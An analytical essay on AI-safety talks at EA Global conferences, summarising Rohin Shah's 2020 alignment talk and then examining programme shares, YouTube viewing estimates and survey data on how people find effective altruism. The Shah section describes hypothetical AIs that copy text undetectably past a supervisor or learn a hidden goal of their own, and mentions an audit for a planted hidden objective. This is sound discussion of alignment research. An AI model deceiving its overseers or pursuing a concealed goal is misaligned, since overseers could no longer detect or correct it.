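In *What's been happening in AI alignment?* (2020), Shah made a weaker claim than earlier speakers had. He argued that AI systems smarter than people could come to dominate the planet, much as people took over the habitats of gorillas, but he didn't say that this would necessarily threaten humanity's survival. He said that people ought to have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI to be good for them, and that they didn't have one yet.

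Garfinkel's objections to the paperclip story hardly apply to this argument, because it leaves the burden of proof with the people building AI. But the argument also proves less, since someone could accept it and still think that the danger is small or that other problems are more urgent.

Shah then went through the field's ideas and their weaknesses. In an "assistance game", for example, the AI doesn't know exactly what a person wants and has to find out. If the person tries to switch it off, it takes this as a sign that it was doing a poor job of helping, and lets them. But such games take an enormous amount of computation to solve. They also need a good model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, which social scientists have found very hard to produce.

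Supervision can fail even when the supervisor is smarter than the AI. Shah imagined an AI that has to write an original novel and has a library to learn from. It copies passages from five books and joins them into a novel that reads well. To catch the copying, the supervisor would have to search thousands of books, unless it could see how the AI had produced the text.

His example of inner alignment began with tic-tac-toe. If you search through computer programs for one that plays well, you may find a program that itself searches for the best move. Training a neural network might likewise produce a network with a goal of its own. That goal would fit the training but could lead to odd behaviour elsewhere. A system that had learned tic-tac-toe might keep trying to get three in a row when playing Connect Four, and lose. This is a possible answer to Garfinkel's point about faces and helicopters,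 since good performance in training doesn't show which goal a system has learned.

In 2020 nobody had produced a clear case of this in a modern AI system. The auditors' later search for a hidden objective doesn't settle the question, because the researchers had put the objective there deliberately. The search gives some support to Shah's view that interpretability would make most other safety methods work better, but the teams with interpretability tools also had the training data, so it's hard to say how much the tools helped.

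Shah also listed forecasting questions that researchers disagreed about, because the answers affect which research is worth doing. One was whether more computing power would be enough to produce powerful AI or deep new insights would be needed. Another was whether a single system would do everything or many separate services would each do one task. Companies have since made AI much more capable by using more computing power, and one model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions. Researchers still argue about whether AI's abilities will suddenly jump, the question that had bothered Garfinkel.

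### Who was on stage

CEA chose the speakers for these talks, and nearly all the transcripts date from before March 2021, when few people outside the field had used a capable chatbot. Sceptics were scarce even then. Garfinkel told his audience that he wasn't a technical researcher and wasn't especially well placed to give his talk, but that he could recommend very little to someone who wanted the sceptical case. A PhD student in machine learning who doubted the risk asked afterwards how to contribute, and Garfinkel suggested talking to people and writing some blog posts.

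## What counts and surveys show about growth and influence

### How much of the programme was about AI

About a tenth of the sessions listed for the 2015 California conference dealt with AI or existential risk. The share was clearly higher by 2022, but counts of that year's programmes vary widely.

One commenter on the EA Forum reported that the 2022 EA Global and EAGx programmes had roughly three topics on AI or longtermism for every one on anything else. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.) Another user listed the talks and events at EA Global London and found a ratio of 4 to 3, with twelve sessions classed as longtermist and nine as something else, such as clean water, alternative proteins or farmed fish.

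Judging by their titles, only four of the 21 sessions (19%) are plainly about AI: a role-playing exercise on AI futures, a walk-through of an interpretability tool, a workshop on research projects, and a talk on how freaked out people should be. The twelve sessions counted as "AI or longtermist" also include two on biosecurity and one on weapons of mass destruction, and the user wasn't sure that such subjects counted as longtermist. Moving those three changes the count from 12–9 to 9–12. The user also thought that five other sessions might belong on neither side, and leaving them out of the original count makes it 10–6. The result therefore depends mostly on the label, and "AI or longtermist" is much wider than "AI".

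CEA has published its own figures for two years. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content* covers EA Global and EAGx in 2022, and CEA's chief executive, Zach, in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, covers the three main stages of EA Global in 2023. Both first set aside "cross-cause" content, such as sessions on growing the movement or choosing between causes, and then divide up the rest. This makes each cause look bigger than it was. As shares of everything counted, the figures come to roughly this:

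| Subject | 2022, EA Global and EAGx | 2023, EA Global main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | 54% | 33% |
| Existential risk | 23% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 9% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 9% | 10% |
| Other causes | 5% | – |

Existential risk's share of talks seems to have nearly doubled in a year, but some of the increase comes from what CEA counted. The 2023 figures leave out EAGx and the smaller rooms, and Zach notes that including workshops and meetups would raise the cross-cause share. Neither year's figures separate AI from pandemics.

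Organisers don't fully control the balance of topics. One EAGx event had fifteen talks or workshops on the effective altruism movement itself, nine on AI, four each on animals, global health and biosecurity, and six on other existential risks. Its organisers had wanted a more even mix, but they found that people inside the movement were more likely to accept an invitation to speak, and that those who work on building the movement were the easiest to book.

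In a comment on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a prospective attendee of a conference in Boston said the organisers had told them to expect about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development, and had set a target of about 15% of the content for the topic. That target is close to the 14% in the table and slightly higher than global health's expected share of the audience.

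There seems to be no comparable split for 2024, 2025 or 2026. CEA devoted its 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities, and dropped the theme in 2025. Zach's opening talk at the 2024 London conference is online as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024). Zach thought it appropriate that AI safety had the most representation in the movement and didn't expect that to change. The 2025 London conference closed with a session on effective altruism's relationship to AI safety, and more than 400 of the 1,596 attendees went to it, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. That is good evidence of interest, though one popular session is little evidence about the rest of the programme.

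### The complaint about newcomers

Some members thought the tilt went well beyond the conferences. In a 2022 Forum discussion, *EA is more than longtermism*, a commenter listed ways CEA and related organisations had pushed people towards AI and the long-run future. AI took up almost 46% of the pages on causes in the second edition of CEA's introductory handbook. From late 2017 to early 2021, the movement's main website had at least three articles on AI or other longtermist causes and none on global poverty. Another commenter noticed that CEA emailed all attendees of the 2022 London conference about William MacAskill's forthcoming book on longtermism and handed out bookmarks for it with the conference passes.

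Max Dalton, who ran CEA at the time, apologised for several of the mistakes on the first commenter's list and said that everything on it dated from around 2017 and 2018. The commenter replied that some of the problems were continuing and gave later examples, including the readings for CEA's introductory course. Dalton wanted CEA to represent the range of expert opinion where it had to divide limited space, as at EA Global. His best guess was that expert opinion leaned 70–80% towards longtermist or existential-risk work. CEA had tried a couple of times to commission a proper survey of people who had spent more than a year comparing causes, but the attempts had failed.

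Linch, a strongly longtermist user, replied that such a survey would be biased because people who spend years comparing causes probably think the best one is hard to spot. Someone who heard about effective altruism in 2013 and went straight to earning money for poverty charities would be less likely to appear in the sample. Linch compared the survey to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. Another commenter compared polling more staff at an institute that hires people who share its worldview to reading more copies of the same newspaper.

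Dalton agreed that selection would be a problem but still preferred a survey to the best guess of CEA's staff. The critics had the stronger argument, and in 2024 Zach largely conceded the point. CEA can justify a focus on existential risk by citing a survey of people at its meeting for the movement's leaders. It then invites more people who work on existential risk to the next meeting, and they answer the next survey.

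CEA's other answer is stronger. Its content policy deliberately shifts introductory material somewhat away from existential risk, because people who see 80% of the content on one area might reasonably conclude that they are supposed to choose it. Conference programmes shift a little further. Existential risk made up about 50% of the cause-specific content in 2022 and 64% on the main stages in 2023, both below Dalton's 70–80%. CEA also points out that most people at its conferences already know the basic ideas, but that doesn't help someone who finds the talks on YouTube, where no programme shows what else was on.

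Ordinary members are more evenly divided between causes than the main-stage talks are. AI risk was the top cause for 31% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement, and global poverty and health for 29%. A Forum user cited these figures when Andreu, a newcomer, asked why at least six of the eleven threads on the Forum's front page were about AI. Zach regards the community as "CEA's team, not its customers" and doesn't think CEA should copy such a split, partly because some members have thought about the question much more than others.

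A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* had talked to several people at EA Global who work on global health, and described their mood as "we're not sure this place is really for us anymore". They have plenty of other places to go, so they could stop attending without much fuss. But another commenter had met someone at EA Global London in 2023 who hadn't known that the conference covered AI safety, and had come only because somebody suggested it after a fellowship on the subject.

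### How many people watch

CEA cut back on filming in 2023 largely because its uploads had drawn few views. YouTube shows a view total for each video, but the totals for this archive are hard to interpret. Some of the 2015 talks spent their first months on Vimeo, when interest in them was presumably highest, and YouTube's totals don't include those views. The totals also don't measure how long people watched.

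Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to deal with the second problem in 2025, when they compared AI safety channels on YouTube. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch, which they usually took to be a third. The result is in viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. They then multiplied by three scores:

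- how influential or otherwise valuable the audience is
- how well the video gets an important message across
- how close the message is to the one they would most like people to hear

Finally, they divided the adjusted viewer-minutes by the cost of the videos, including the creators' unpaid time. Good channels got about 150 to 300 per dollar.

By the same method, an EA Global talk would need roughly 50,000 views to reach 150 viewer-minutes per dollar. This assumes that the talk lasts half an hour and people watch a third of it, so each view counts as ten minutes, and that all three scores are set at 1. It also assumes that each recording costs about $3,300, based on CEA's estimate of $50,000 per stage and a guess of 15 talks on each stage over a weekend.

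The scores make a large difference, though. Abramovitch and Chen gave Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, an audience score of 12. If a conference talk had an equally valuable audience and got its message across half as well as his videos do, a little over 8,000 views would be enough. Even without any adjustment, the talk would need fewer than 3,000 views to beat the 8 viewer-minutes that a dollar buys in YouTube advertising.

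So a talk with a few thousand views may not be a failure, if the figure of 12 is right. Abramovitch had asked about fifty people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. There is no such evidence about people who watch EA Global talks. The assumption that viewers watch a third of a talk may also be too high, since one creator in the comparison reported an average of 12% for his most popular podcasts. At 12%, a talk would need nearly three times as many views to reach the same total viewing time.

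Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's channel. To match that, a thousand half-hour conference talks would need an average of about 3,200 views each, if each view lasted about ten minutes.

Miles is now one of many people covering AI safety on YouTube. James Brobin's *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube*, from January 2026, counts at least nineteen AI safety channels with more than 10,000 subscribers, nine of them with more than 100,000. The top three results for "AI extinction risk" had over ten million views each, so somebody who searches for that phrase is unlikely to end up at a conference lecture. But Brobin found that a search for "wild animal suffering" brought up mostly lectures from the movement's conferences, because hardly anyone else had covered it. AI governance was also among the subjects with the least popular videos,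 so the archive's talks on it may face less competition.

### Watching and acting

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* makes a more basic objection to viewer-minutes, which is that if the goal is to get people to act, it's better to count their actions. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A much more polished video that the channel Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views. After talking to people at both organisations, the essay's author believes it led to far fewer emails.

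The author also makes videos and had scored badly in the original comparison, so some scepticism is fair. The second half of the example also relies on conversations, not a published count. Still, the gap in views is so large that the general point probably holds. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video and more often act on something long, which would favour hour-long lectures over clips.

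Emails are unusually easy to count, but a career change can take years and have many causes, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also quotes Chen's list of three things a video can do: introduce people to a subject, persuade them to act, or inform people who already work on it. Most conference talks on AI seem suited to the third. Christiano's tree of alignment problems would be a strange introduction to the subject, but it could be very useful to someone choosing a research project, and a hundred such viewers might matter more than a hundred thousand others.

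The 2020 online conferences give some idea of how much registered attendees watch. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) estimated that the 1,389 people at EAGxVirtual viewed about 5,000 hours of content. That is 300,000 minutes, as much viewing time as 30,000 views of the half-hour talk above. In a survey, a third of attendees said they had changed their mind about something, and half said they had changed their plans. Those figures are high, but attendees also had nearly 2,500 meetings through the conference's networking app, and the survey results don't separate the effects of the talks from those of the meetings.

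### How people find the movement

Brobin's main evidence that the movement is weak on YouTube comes from the EA Survey 2024. Less than 12% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through podcasts, TED talks and other videos combined. Personal contacts were the most common source (17.9%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8%), then books, articles and blog posts (12.7%).

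Even 12% is far too high an estimate for the archive. Much of that figure comes from podcasts, and about half of the people who named a podcast meant Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. EA Global recordings would mostly fall under videos other than TED talks, which 2% of men and 0.4% of women chose. That group also includes everyone who came through an unrelated YouTuber. One commenter on Brobin's essay discovered the movement through a video by Alex O'Connor, and another says the French branch exists largely because of two YouTubers from outside it.

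The survey is also biased, because 18.5% of respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, while the shares for other sources change less. A bigger problem is that the survey asks people how they found effective altruism. Someone who watched a talk on alignment and took a job at an AI company without ever joining the movement probably wouldn't fill it in.

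The conferences score much higher on another question, which asked what had been important for getting involved. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 15% chose EA Global. The share was 24.9% among highly engaged members and 3.3% among the less engaged. Some of that gap must arise because people who are already committed are more likely to apply and to get in.

CEA's own figures are also about the events. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) reported over 18,000 attendees since 2018 and over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or eight or nine each. The attendee figure presumably includes repeat visits, and one staff member had been to ten events. Attendees rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time, though having just enjoyed a weekend with friends may have biased their ratings.

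None of this measures the videos, and the figures from 2020 suggest that people attend mainly to meet each other. When EA Global went online that spring, attendees made an average of 4.4 new connections, down from 7.2 in San Francisco the year before, and they were less likely to recommend the event. CEA had less than a month to arrange it, which probably contributed to the weaker results. EAGxVirtual got a better rating a few months later, but its attendees averaged only 4.9 new connections.

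More recent reports follow the same pattern. Zach and Oscar (2026) wrote that 8% of the people at the 2025 New York conference signed a pledge there to give away part of their income. They reported 15% more social media followers, but gave no figures for recorded talks. Solar (2026), in *David Solar's quick takes*, expected over 1,500 people in London that May and already had more applications than the year before. The conferences' growth evidently doesn't have to depend on people watching the recordings.

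### Traces of individual talks

The clearest case of a session with consequences is a panel on aquatic animals at London in 2022. Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) put it together, and it included Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla of the Shrimp Welfare Project. Rob Wiblin then did an interview about the project for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the project began to get much more attention. Li's account in CEA's anniversary post is fairly strong evidence because it names the people and gives the order of events. But the project and published research on shrimp welfare already existed, and CEA was picking out a success to celebrate. It also isn't clear that the recording of the panel played any part.

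In a smaller case, Angela Aristizabal learned about the EA Forum by watching a talk at EAGxVirtual in 2020 and wrote a post on the movement's geographic diversity. She met people from Brazil through the comments and later worked with them on a project for the organisation Generation Pledge. The talk plainly had an effect, though an invitation to post on a website is easier to act on than an argument about superintelligence.

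The evidence of influence is weaker for the AI talks. The EA Forum's page on AI alignment lists the written version of Christiano's 2019 talk, so somebody thought it worth reading, but the Forum belongs to CEA, and a place on a university syllabus would be stronger evidence. Garfinkel's talk was still attracting comments four years later, which suggests that people kept finding it, but neither example shows that anyone changed what they were working on.

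The accounts of people who changed their minds about AI mostly involve conversation. One student at CEA's 2020 Student Summit had believed AI policy required a PhD in machine learning. In a one-to-one meeting, a more experienced member explained that a master's degree was probably ideal, and the student began to seriously consider a career in AI policy.

Zach took much longer to persuade. A college friend argued for AI safety in many hours of phone calls over the years, without success. Zach thought it was a delusion of privileged tech workers who wanted to feel important. That changed after Zach took a job at Open Philanthropy, mainly to work on global health, and spent many hours talking to people who disagreed about AI. They were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor, which made it hard to keep thinking they were just engineers looking to get rich.
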